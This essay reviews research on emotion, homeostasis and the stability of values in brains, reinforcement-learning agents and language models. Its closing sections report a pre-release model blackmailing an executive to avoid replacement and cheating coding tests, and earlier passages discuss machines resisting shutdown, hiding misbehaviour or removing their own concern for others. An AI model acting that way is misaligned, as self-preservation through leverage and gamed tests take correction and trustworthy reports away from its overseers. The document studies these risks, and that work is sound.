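People who suffer ventromedial damage as adults learned moral rules while their brains were healthy. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who were injured before they were 16 months old. Their basic intellectual abilities were normal, but their social behavior was severely impaired, as in patients injured later. Unlike those patients, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, and Anderson and colleagues compared their condition to psychopathy.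 Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that emotion may be more important for acquiring values than for remembering them.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, manipulation, and a lack of guilt or concern for others. Researchers have long disagreed about whether psychopaths understand morality. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders, unlike other offenders, did not distinguish acts that hurt people from acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested a larger group of offenders with a method that gave them less reason to exaggerate their moral concern. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders distinguished the two kinds of act. Many psychopaths probably know what other people consider wrong but care less about it.

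Some evidence suggests that somatic markers are also weak in psychopathy. Bechara and colleagues cite a 2002 study that reported weak markers in people with psychopathic traits below the clinical level. But psychopathic traits usually appear early in life, so we can't learn from these cases what happens when someone who already has good values loses the emotions that go with them.

Frontotemporal dementia is more informative because it usually begins in middle age or later. In its behavioral variant, a considerate person may become tactless, lose interest in her family's troubles, or start to shoplift. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* groups these patients with people who have ventromedial damage, since both have shallow social emotions, little empathy and a greater readiness to approve of harming one person to save others. A lifetime of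 acting on a value evidently doesn't guarantee that it will survive the loss of these circuits. However, the disease also weakens self-control and judgment, so a patient who steals may have stopped caring about honesty, or may still care but be unable to resist.

### From lost tissue to neuromodulators

All of this evidence concerns damaged or unusual circuits, so it bears only indirectly on neuromodulators. Losing the ventromedial cortex removes a place where dopamine and serotonin act, but it also ends everything else the region does. The damage is also permanent, while the effect of a chemical can fade within hours.

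Damasio's hypothesis did include neuromodulators. He suggested that an emotional reaction could trigger the release of dopamine, which would bias a person's reasoning without her knowing it. In 2005, Bechara and colleagues named dopamine and serotonin as possible carriers of the marker's influence but left the question to future research. Studying the patients can't answer that question, and a better test would change one of these chemicals for a few hours in healthy people, then check whether the skin response before a bad choice disappears and whether their choices get worse along with it.

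### Machines that recognize, express or have emotions

In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, the engineer Rosalind Picard used evidence from Damasio's patients to argue that computers might need something like emotion to make good decisions, as well as to get along with people. She distinguished machines that recognize emotions, machines that express them and machines that have them. Call-center software that detects an angry voice recognizes emotion, and a robot that smiles expresses it. A machine would have emotions in the sense relevant here if events triggered an internal state that changed what it learned or chose.

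Most work since then has been about recognizing and expressing emotions. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes recognition as the main use of emotion in AI, often as a step toward more sensitive dialogue. A system that recognizes a caller's anger can soothe her and still cheat her, because detecting her anger doesn't give it a reason to treat her well.

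A smaller group of researchers has built emotion into reinforcement learning agents. Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker surveyed this work in 2018. In some agents, emotions come from bodily needs, which the next section covers. In others, they come from judgments about events, such as how new or controllable they are, or from changes in expected reward. The emotion may then alter the reward the agent learns from, the way it learns, or its choice of action. In some agents, the emotion is only displayed.

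The designer's choice among these can reverse the emotion's effect. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 6 for taking a shortcut over a wet ramp and 4 for going the long way. If the ramp triggers a "fear" signal of −8 and the designer adds half of it to the reward, the shortcut is worth only 6 − 4 = 2. The robot learns to go the long way, and that preference remains after the fear has passed. But fear could instead make the robot explore less, by raising the inverse temperature β from 0.5 to 2. With its estimates still at 6 and 4, the robot would then take the shortcut 98 percent of the time instead of 73 percent, until the fear faded.

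The builders of these agents mostly tested whether emotion made learning faster, whether the simulated emotions rose and fell believably, and whether people responded well to the robot. These are sensible engineering goals, but meeting them doesn't show that the agent's priorities became steadier. Adding an emotional term to the reward could even make them less steady, because an agent that learns from reward plus fear no longer pursues quite what its designer specified.

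### Sentipolis and emotional amnesia

Language models raise the question in a new form, because researchers can give a model an emotional state by describing one in its context. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 simulated characters in a small town. They wanted to fix what they call emotional amnesia, where ordinary simulated characters who argue bitterly in the morning may chat pleasantly at noon as though nothing had happened.

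Each Sentipolis character has three numbers, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Each runs from −1 to 1. The numbers change quickly during a conversation and more slowly when the character reflects on past events. They also decay toward zero:

new state = old state × 2^(−time elapsed / half-life)

The half-life is two hours, so if the argument lowers Bob's pleasure to −0.8 and nothing else happens, his pleasure will be about −0.71 after 20 minutes, −0.4 after two hours and −0.2 after four. The program translates the numbers into a short description of how Bob feels and adds it to his prompt. It also stores each memory with the emotion that went with it, so recalling the argument can bring back some of the anger. The language model doesn't change, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that it feels anything.

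The simulation covered 12 hours of town life. Three other language models scored the characters on a ten-point scale. Human linguists checked a sample and mostly agreed with the one model they were compared with. For characters played by GPT-5.2, emotional continuity rose from about 2.1 to 6.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's scoring. These characters also became more believable, but those played by the smaller GPT-4o-mini became less believable, perhaps because they overacted.

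The closest thing to a measure of values was a score for following social rules, from −10 for serious violations to 0 for none. Most penalties were small, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 0 to −0.58 depending on the judge. Kimi-K2 had the largest, at −2.74 from the strictest judge. When Fu and colleagues disconnected its emotional state from memory and dialogue, its score improved by 1.5 points. They regard mild rule-breaking as realistic because upset people sometimes behave badly. That is reasonable in a simulation of human society, but the improvement suggests that a lasting emotional state can weaken an agent's adherence to social rules instead of steadying it. The linguists' sample contained too few violations to check this score, and none of the measures shows whether a character's priorities stayed the same from morning to evening.

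Sun and colleagues changed emotion in the language model Qwen3-8B by adjusting its internal activity along dimensions for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, rather than by describing emotion in words. Their method is related to the emotion vectors discussed in a later section. They tested the model on logic, mathematics, coding and storytelling, also tested planning by an agent built on the model, and found that moderate settings usually worked best.

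They also tested responses to harmful requests, which is closer to testing values. A slightly unpleasant state reduced the rate of unsafe output by 52.7 percent compared with a neutral one. A strong sense of dominance also reduced it, but partly because the model said it couldn't answer. These figures are for the best of several settings, so some of the improvement may be luck. Still, the results show that an emotional setting can change how often a model produces unsafe output, just as citalopram changed the price people put on a stranger's pain. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the model's priorities had changed in unrelated situations.

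### Language models play the Iowa task

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) brought the two lines of research together in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* by having emotional language models play the Iowa game. They used four fairly small models, GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model first wrote a scene of about 100 words that would make it feel a certain emotion, without naming the emotion. One angry scene described a friend losing a job unfairly. Before the game began, the researchers put the scene into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling.

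They also varied the agent built around each model. One design received a list of past results, another wrote out its reasoning before each choice, and a third, Reflexion, kept short notes on what it had learned. The agents improved with experience, and Reflexion's progress was closest to people's.

Emotion had no reliable effect on average. In the detailed comparison of anger with a neutral state, only two of 48 statistical tests across 12 combinations of model and agent were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In people, by contrast, an earlier experiment found that a happy mood speeds up improvement early in the game.

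Anger did seem to matter in some settings. Among Reflexion agents running GPT-oss-20b, those that had started badly recovered less well over the next 20 rounds if they were "angry," which Ho and colleagues interpret as reduced sensitivity to penalties. In the simplest design, anger made the agent settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier with Qwen2.5-7B, but later with GPT-oss-20b. Neither change consistently led to better or worse choices afterward. Because there were so many combinations to compare, some of these patterns may be due to chance.

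The experiment could also have missed a small average effect. For Reflexion agents, it could reliably detect only shifts of at least three or four choices in a block of 20. A paragraph of angry text at the start of a game is also a weak imitation of anger. Human readers identified the intended emotion about 95 percent of the time, which confirms that the text was angry but not that the model was in an angry state 50 rounds later. Ho and colleagues measured points and deck choices, so their results concern learning, not values.

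### Must an agent without emotion be like a psychopath?

A psychopath knows the rules but isn't moved by them. A language model can also recite the rules, and if it has no emotions, it may seem to have the same defect. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues defended a version of this argument in *Science Robotics*. They observed that work on artificial empathy concentrates on understanding and displaying feelings, and neglects sharing them. A machine that can predict what will hurt someone but isn't affected by the hurt has the kind of empathy that a con artist uses. They propose making machines vulnerable, so that harm to others can matter to the machines.

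The patient evidence gives this argument some support. E.V.R.'s case shows that knowledge and good reasoning don't ensure good choices in people, and the two adults with early damage suggest that a person who never has normal emotional reactions may not acquire normal moral understanding. Language models have a similar gap between the values in their questionnaire answers and those in their writing.

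But a psychopath still has motives. He wants money, status or excitement, and he may be quick to anger. He is dangerous because he has these wants without concern for others. A system without any emotions wouldn't automatically have his selfish wants or the reasons to cheat that come with them. It could still do harm in pursuit of whatever goal its training gave it, depending on the goal.

Concern for others may also have sources besides shared feeling. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that some autistic people find it hard to empathize yet are deeply conscientious, because they care about having good reasons for what they do. Later research weakens her example, since many autistic people do share others' distress even when they have trouble recognizing it. Her broader point still holds, because a person can return a lost wallet on principle without picturing the owner's relief.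 In a language model, post-training may serve some of the functions that emotion serves in people, by directly strengthening honest answers and refusals to cause harm. Finding out whether it does so reliably requires studying the training itself, not relying on the analogy with psychopathy.

The analogy with psychopathy also gives little reason to expect a model's values to drift. Psychopathic traits tend to persist for years, so a psychopath's indifference to others may be one of his more stable traits. If a model without emotions were like him, we should expect it to have bad but stable values. Frontotemporal dementia is a closer parallel to drift, because the patient loses a concern for others that she used to have. But she loses it because brain tissue dies, and a model's weights don't decay with use.

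## Bodily needs, set points and limits on any one goal

Unlike a language model, a person has a body that needs constant upkeep, and its needs change what she pursues from hour to hour. A thirsty hiker badly wants a glass of water, but after three glasses she doesn't want a fourth. Fatigue likewise makes her want rest until she has had enough. Homeostasis, which keeps a quantity near a target level or set point, is the clearest example in biology of a stabilizing process. Some researchers want to build it into machines, partly to stop them from pursuing one goal without limit and partly to give them a reason to care about harm to others.

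### From the stomach to dopamine

The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, monitors the body's energy stores through hormones in the blood. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how these hormones affect dopamine. Leptin, which reflects stored fat, and insulin, which reflects available carbohydrate, both reduce feeding and the activity of dopamine neurons. Ghrelin, which signals hunger, increases both. Dopamine neurons have receptors for all three hormones, and they also receive input from hypothalamic cells that release orexin, a chemical that excites them when the animal is short of food. Hunger should therefore increase the prediction error that a meal produces, so a hungry animal should learn more from finding one.

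Thirst and salt appetite seem to work similarly. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) describe a pathway that carries information about the body's fluid balance to dopamine neurons, and report that mice can learn to prefer the drinks that rehydrate them best. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the dopamine response to salt depends on both its taste and whether the animal needs it.

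Food and water take time to reach the blood, so the brain has to estimate their benefit from taste. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. When the water came by mouth, they pecked more and more until they had drunk enough. When a tube delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, they never learned to peck. When they received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Animals seem to learn what to seek from taste, but stop based on the state of their body.

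### Reward as the relief of a need

The learning equations in earlier sections take the reward, r, as given. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the body supplies it. They define an animal's drive, D, as its distance from its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity, such as blood sugar, and h₁* is its set point. The sum covers every quantity the body regulates, and n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward from an event is the amount by which it reduces drive:

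r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal regulates only food and water, and both n and m are 2, which makes drive a straight-line distance. The animal is 30 units short of food, and each meal adds 20 units. The table shows how much each of three meals in a row is worth to the animal.

| Meal | Food level relative to set point | Reward if it isn't thirsty | Reward if it is 40 units short of water |
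|---|---|---|---|
| First | −30 → −10 | 30 − 10 = +20 | 50 − 41.2 = +8.8 |
| Second | −10 → +10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 41.2 − 41.2 = 0 |
| Third | +10 → +30 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 41.2 − 50 = −8.8 |

The meals are identical, but the first has a high value, the second has none and the third has a negative value. The second has no value because it leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below it before eating. Thirst makes the first meal less rewarding, which fits many experiments in which one strong need suppresses interest in others. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behavior.

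Keramati and Gutkin prefer n to be larger than m, and both to be larger than 1. With these values, the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal, and the animal avoids risks. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. For an animal 30 units short, a guaranteed 10 units of food lowers the drive from 900 to 400, so it is worth 500. A coin flip between 20 units and nothing is worth either 800 or 0, which averages 400, so the animal prefers the guaranteed meal.

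They also proved that an animal that maximizes its future reward will keep its total deviation from the set points as small as possible, but only if it discounts the future (γ below 1). Without discounting, losses and later gains cancel out, so total reward depends only on the animal's starting and final states. An animal that starved for a month and then recovered would collect the same total reward as one that was never hungry. Discounting makes early relief count for more, so the animal heads for its set points without delay.

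Animals can also learn to prevent a deviation. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, a signal came before each injection of alcohol, which lowered the animals' body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

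In this theory, bodily needs change how much each option is worth at the moment, but they normally don't change the set points. This adaptation may extend to how animals treat one another. Yoshida and colleagues cite an experiment in which a shortage of energy made animals less likely to help. If people respond in the same way, a nurse who has missed two meals may be short with a patient even though she cares about him as much as ever, and eating should restore her patience.

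The theory fits needs better than it fits most values. Social contact may well have something like a set point, since Yoshida and colleagues also cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate it much as they regulate food intake. But someone who has told the truth all morning has no less reason to tell it in the afternoon, and too much honesty doesn't harm her the way overeating does. If homeostasis stabilizes her honesty, it probably does so indirectly, by keeping hunger or exhaustion from crowding out her other concerns.

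### When enough is enough

In a well-known AI safety thought experiment, a machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything else in the world to do it. An agent with a set point of 100 paperclips would lose reward by making the 101st. If it had several needs, the others would grow while it worked on one and eventually become more urgent.

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents stayed within limits even though they didn't know at first which states were dangerous. The 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point and could move one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, none went more than 61 units away. Each step away from the set point brought a small penalty, so the agents learned to turn back long before they reached an extreme.

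The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic goals would make AI systems safer. Once an agent has met its targets, it can rest instead of seeking further improvements. It also has less to gain from extreme measures, because pushing a quantity too far past its target harms even the goal of regulating that quantity.

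Money is a difficult case. Keramati and Gutkin explain the desire for it as learned, since money predicts food and comfort as the light predicted juice for the monkeys in the section on dopamine. A full stomach removes the reason to eat now, but no sum of money removes every risk of future hunger, illness or eviction, so a little more always helps. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people set themselves financial targets, which act as set points. But nothing in the body holds such a target in place, so someone who reaches her first million can decide that she needs two. The desire for status may be even harder to satisfy, because a person loses rank whenever a rival overtakes her.

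In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) treats goals like money separately from bodily needs. In his simulated worlds, an agent loses points for having too little or too much food and water, but can collect gold without an upper limit. He suggests giving such goals diminishing returns, so each extra coin is worth less than the last. This encourages the agent to spread its efforts, but gives it no reason to stop collecting.

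The limit also weakens if some reward doesn't depend on need. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for very tasty food. With a bonus of 5, the second meal in the table would be worth 5 instead of nothing, so an animal that wasn't thirsty would eat it and end up above its set point. The third meal would still be worth −15. In their simulations, agents with access to tasty food settled above the set point. Keramati and Gutkin also cite evidence that drugs that activate dopamine receptors cause overeating long after the body has enough energy. This fits the binge eating of some Parkinson's patients and suggests that a disturbed reward signal can override even a well-regulated need.

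Set points can move. Yoshida and colleagues describe an extension of the theory to cocaine addiction, in which simulated users take more and more of the drug. If the set point rises with each dose, the pull toward it no longer protects the user from excess.

Even a fixed target may not prevent extreme behavior, because an agent can always try to become more certain that it has met the target. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin might build a fortress around the bin. A commenter on Pihlakas's article suggests that even a lazy agent could copy itself, remove the laziness from the copy and leave the copy to build the fortress. Pihlakas answers that a well-designed agent would have other goals, which the copy's work could damage, and that it would be answerable for whatever it built. He adds that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He thereby concedes much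 of the objection, since the agent's restraint then depends on its designers having included all the right goals.

### Machines that can be harmed

A machine can have limits on its goals without having anything at stake. Man and Damasio (2019) went further in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* and proposed machines that must keep themselves in working order. They drew on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, and argued that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as an overarching goal, as living things do. This goal would give the machine motivation and a way to judge its own behavior, much as feelings do for people.

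Man and Damasio expected such a robot's basic goals and values to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed," as quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project. The robot might well discover that a charged battery matters, and its recurring need for charge would help keep that value stable. But it would come to value honesty only if honesty helped it survive.

*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable) describes a version that gives developers more control. The machine monitors variables that represent its "health," which bad actions disturb and good actions restore. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea. But some part of the machine would have to recognize which actions were bad. Building a detector for lies into a robot, for example, is as hard as seeing how the brainstem could contain one.

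In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a form of vulnerability in a small network that recognized handwritten digits. After every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 would raise its learning rate slightly, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 would lower it. The network ingested the digit only if it estimated that the change would help it classify recent images more accurately. To make the environment unstable, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that an image of a zero might count as a nine.

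When labels rarely changed, the self-regulating network was slightly less accurate than one with a fixed learning rate. With 500 label swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. It raised its learning rate when changes were frequent, which is roughly the role Yu and Dayan assign to noradrenaline and acetylcholine. But it tended to keep the rate high after changes became less frequent. A persistently high learning rate makes a network more adaptable but not more stable, so it would be poor at preserving a value it had already learned.

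It is also doubtful that vulnerability produced the benefit. In the paper's pseudocode, the network's guess about a digit determines the change in learning rate even when the guess is wrong, so misreading a digit doesn't reverse the predicted effect. The comparison networks had learning rates that were either fixed or drifted randomly. A network that tried a higher and a lower rate on recent images, without being vulnerable, might have done as well.

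More recent machines use internal needs in simpler ways. The agents in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) use resources more sparingly as their internal deficits grow, for instance when energy runs low. This is useful in a delivery robot, but it does not affect how the robot treats people.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that vulnerability can lead to empathy. If a machine had a need of its own, some things would count as harm to it. Empathy would then extend its concern about harm to other people, so that it acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself," as Damasio puts it in Crable's article.

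### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether simulated agents with needs would help each other. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and at each step either eats or passes some to a partner that has no other supply. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step high energy has a 10 percent chance of becoming low. The simulation ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

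An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some versions, the researchers coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to that of the agent with food:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

If the agent with food is full and its partner is hungry, D is 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. Passing food reduces D to about 0.08. Without coupling, the partner's hunger adds nothing to D, so passing food brings no reward and uses up a turn in which the agent could have eaten.

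Agents that could observe their partner's energy but were not coupled to it rarely shared food. They could recognize the partner's state without being affected by it. Coupled agents kept up both their own energy and their partners'. Those that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could observe it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

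In a harder version, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. It also had to infer the partner's energy from an "expression" of five numbers, which it learned to do from how its own expression changed with its energy. On average, the pair survived about 350 steps with observation alone, about 2,150 with coupling alone, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both. The averages with coupling are uncertain by several hundred steps.

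Coupling clearly works in these simulations, but the result is almost built in, because the researchers made the partner's need part of the agent's own and the agent then acted to relieve it. The formula also suggests that an agent doesn't have to be vulnerable to be concerned for others. If we removed D(own), the agent would still have a reason to feed its partner. The agent itself would starve in this simulation, but a machine that doesn't need food would not.

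The agent's own needs did help it read its partner, because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. People and machines don't, so a robot that has learned what its own low battery looks like has learned very little about a patient's pain.

The experiment also doesn't show that concern built in this way would last. The weight stayed at 0.5 because the researchers fixed it. If an agent could change the weight, setting it to zero would instantly reduce D from 1.55 to 0.05 while the partner went hungry. A developer who relied on coupling would have to prevent the agent from changing the weight to reduce D.

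### Language models with two targets to hold

Telling a language model to keep a quantity near a target tests whether the model can respect a limit, though it doesn't give the model a need. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in *BioBlue*. Both models are now old, and a February 2026 revision of the paper still covers only these two, so the results may not apply to current models.

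At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes then pushed the level up or down. The model could see all its past choices, their effects and the points they earned. In the tasks with a target, it gained 1 point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Each model played each task 10 times.

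Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to regulate, but when they had two, they often succeeded for dozens of steps and then drove one far above its target. In another task, the models had to build up two totals together. Each extra unit earned less as a total grew, and the models were penalized for imbalance. The table describes three of the clearest failures.

| Task | Model | How the failure began | Result at step 100 |
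|---|---|---|---|
| Hold two quantities at 100 | GPT-4o mini | After about 40 good steps | One was 5 above target, the other 227 above |
| Hold two quantities at 100 | GPT-4o mini | Excess from step 8, steadily growing doses from step 31 | One was 3 above target, the other 10,978 above |
| Build up two totals together | Claude 3.5 Haiku | After eight fairly balanced steps | One total was 1,076, the other 154 |

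The scoring gave the models no reason to act like this. Near the end of the second run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points but lost about 110,000 for the excess. In the third run, Claude 3.5 Haiku's last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 if it had added them to the neglected total. GPT-4o mini made the same kind of mistake in one run even with instructions to balance the two totals.

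Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have imitated their own earlier choices instead of responding to the current state. The second run supports this, because the doses there mostly rose by exactly five units each time, as if the model were continuing a number pattern. They also suggest that training may leave models with a tendency to maximize when they are unsure, or that long repetition may shift their internal activity. Their results can't separate these explanations. The paper illustrates types of failure but gives no overall rates, so the table doesn't show how often each failure occurred.

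These failures resemble value drift in behavior, since nobody intended them and the models respected the limits at first. They also show how an instruction differs from a bodily need. When an animal overeats, the surplus acts on the same circuits that make food attractive, so each further meal appeals less. For the models, the penalty was one more number in a lengthening text, and a strong pattern of past choices could outweigh it. A later section covers drift in long tasks and methods that limit a model's internal activity directly.

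### Protecting itself against its users

A machine that can be harmed may try to prevent the harm, even when the people responsible for it want to switch it off. The animals that warmed up before an alcohol injection suggest how this could develop. If a technician usually arrived before a loss of power, a robot that regulated its own power supply might learn to avoid the technician, even if it didn't dislike people and had never been told to survive.

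Man and colleagues acknowledge the danger of machines that protect themselves. They point to a solution that Man and Damasio had already considered, which is to give the machines more feelings, including empathy, so that they understand the interests of others. Yoshida and Man's formula shows why this might not be enough. When both agents are hungry, eating leaves the agent with a drive of 1.55, while feeding its partner leaves it with about 3.02, so it feeds itself first. It would feed its partner first if the weight on the partner's hunger were above 1 instead of 0.5. Empathy protects users in a conflict only if the machine gives their harm more weight than its own and judges that harm correctly.

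Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept shutdown more readily than maximizing agents, because an agent that has met its targets has little to gain by staying on. This holds if the targets concern its work, such as delivering 100 paperclips, but not if they include its own power supply or continued operation, as Man and Damasio's proposal implies. Shutdown would then be about the largest possible deviation from those targets, and a limited goal could give the agent as strong a reason to resist as an unlimited one.

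Pihlakas would also give the agent goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators, which he compares to a partial off switch. These goals might restrain the agent, but they would come from its designers and would not require it to be vulnerable. A developer could therefore limit an agent's goals, and even give it concern for others, without adding a drive for self-preservation.

People have strong needs and still sometimes risk their lives for strangers, so self-preservation doesn't rule out values that override it. But nobody has shown that a machine would acquire such values from having a body to protect. Threats are unlikely to instill such values. Crable warns that threatening to shut down an AI system for misbehaving could encourage it to avoid detection. A machine that had something to lose would have more reason to hide what it had done.

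There is also a moral objection to making machines vulnerable. *Artificial consciousness* describes a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into conscious machines, because they might suffer. Nothing in these simulations suggests that the agents felt hungry. But if a future machine suffered when its needs went unmet, its users would have to consider its interests as well as their own before switching it off.

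## Emotion representations inside language models

Language models were not built with neuromodulators or bodily needs, but they have learned a great deal about emotion from human writing. A furious customer and a satisfied one write different emails, so a model that can represent fury is better at predicting what comes next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report finding representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing these representations changed what the model preferred and how often it misbehaved.

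The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns don't show that the model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this usage to talking about a laptop's memory. People do so without supposing that the laptop experiences remembering, and "emotion" can have the same purely functional meaning.

### Finding an emotion vector

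As a language model processes text, every token (a word or part of a word) gives rise to long lists of numbers, the model's internal activity. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to the concept of one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they calculated

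emotion vector = average activity in stories about this emotion − average activity across all emotions

If the activity were only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in the desperate stories and (2, 2) across all emotions, the "desperate" vector would be the difference, (3, 0). Only the first number would then matter for judging how desperate a new passage is. The researchers also removed patterns that varied a lot in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably reflected something other than emotion.

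They checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents and found that each was most active in passages that expressed the matching emotion. In a more demanding test, they changed only one number in a message from a user who says he has taken some Tylenol and feels great. When they raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was just as cheerful. The vector evidently reflected the meaning of the situation and not just the emotional words in it.

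### Pleasantness and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their pleasantness and their arousal, or intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 vectors differed most. The first accounted for 26 percent of the variation and correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The second accounted for 15 percent and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Both comparisons used only the 45 emotions that had human ratings.

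Two independent teams repeated this analysis on open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used a version of Gemma 2 27B that had only been pretrained. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two much smaller models that had also been post-trained. The figures for these two are the highest from any layer.

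| Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The result for pleasantness is robust, but the one for arousal is fragile. In the two small models, the arousal result depended on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Apertus instead of Gemma, the correlations with arousal were at most 0.17 and 0.21. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a distinct direction only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers.

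A map of emotions like this is not very surprising, as Sofroniew and colleagues say. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness even in the fixed lists of numbers that Gemma assigns to single tokens before it processes context. The map shows that models learn how people use emotion words. Whether the map matters for values depends on what happens when researchers change the corresponding activity inside the model, and neither replication did this.

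### Bliss, hostility and Elo points

To measure Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues made it choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which chess players use to rate one another. On the usual scale, the chance of choosing one activity over another depends on how many points it is ahead, d:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two activities with equal scores each win half the time, and an activity 400 points ahead of another wins about 91 percent of the time. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

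Claude tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). To test whether the vectors affected these choices, the researchers used steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity. They added one vector at a time while Claude read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 percent of them with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added.

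These effects are large for close choices but small compared with the gap in score between Claude's best and worst options. At the scores above, Claude would choose fraud over formatting data about 1 percent of the time. If steering with "blissful" raised fraud's score by the average 212 points, that would rise to about 3 percent. This looks more like a change in how much an option appeals at the moment than a reversal of priorities. The steering was also strong, at half the typical size of the model's activity. Stating a preference between two descriptions is also very different from acting on it.

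### Blackmail and cheating

The next experiments tested behavior. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does.

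Steering toward "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering toward "calm" made it less common. Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Unpleasant emotions therefore don't all have the same effect, since nervousness seems to make blackmail less likely while desperation makes it more likely.

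The researchers found the same pattern in coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a trick that would satisfy the tests without solving the general problem. The activity subsided once the trick worked. Steering toward "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it.

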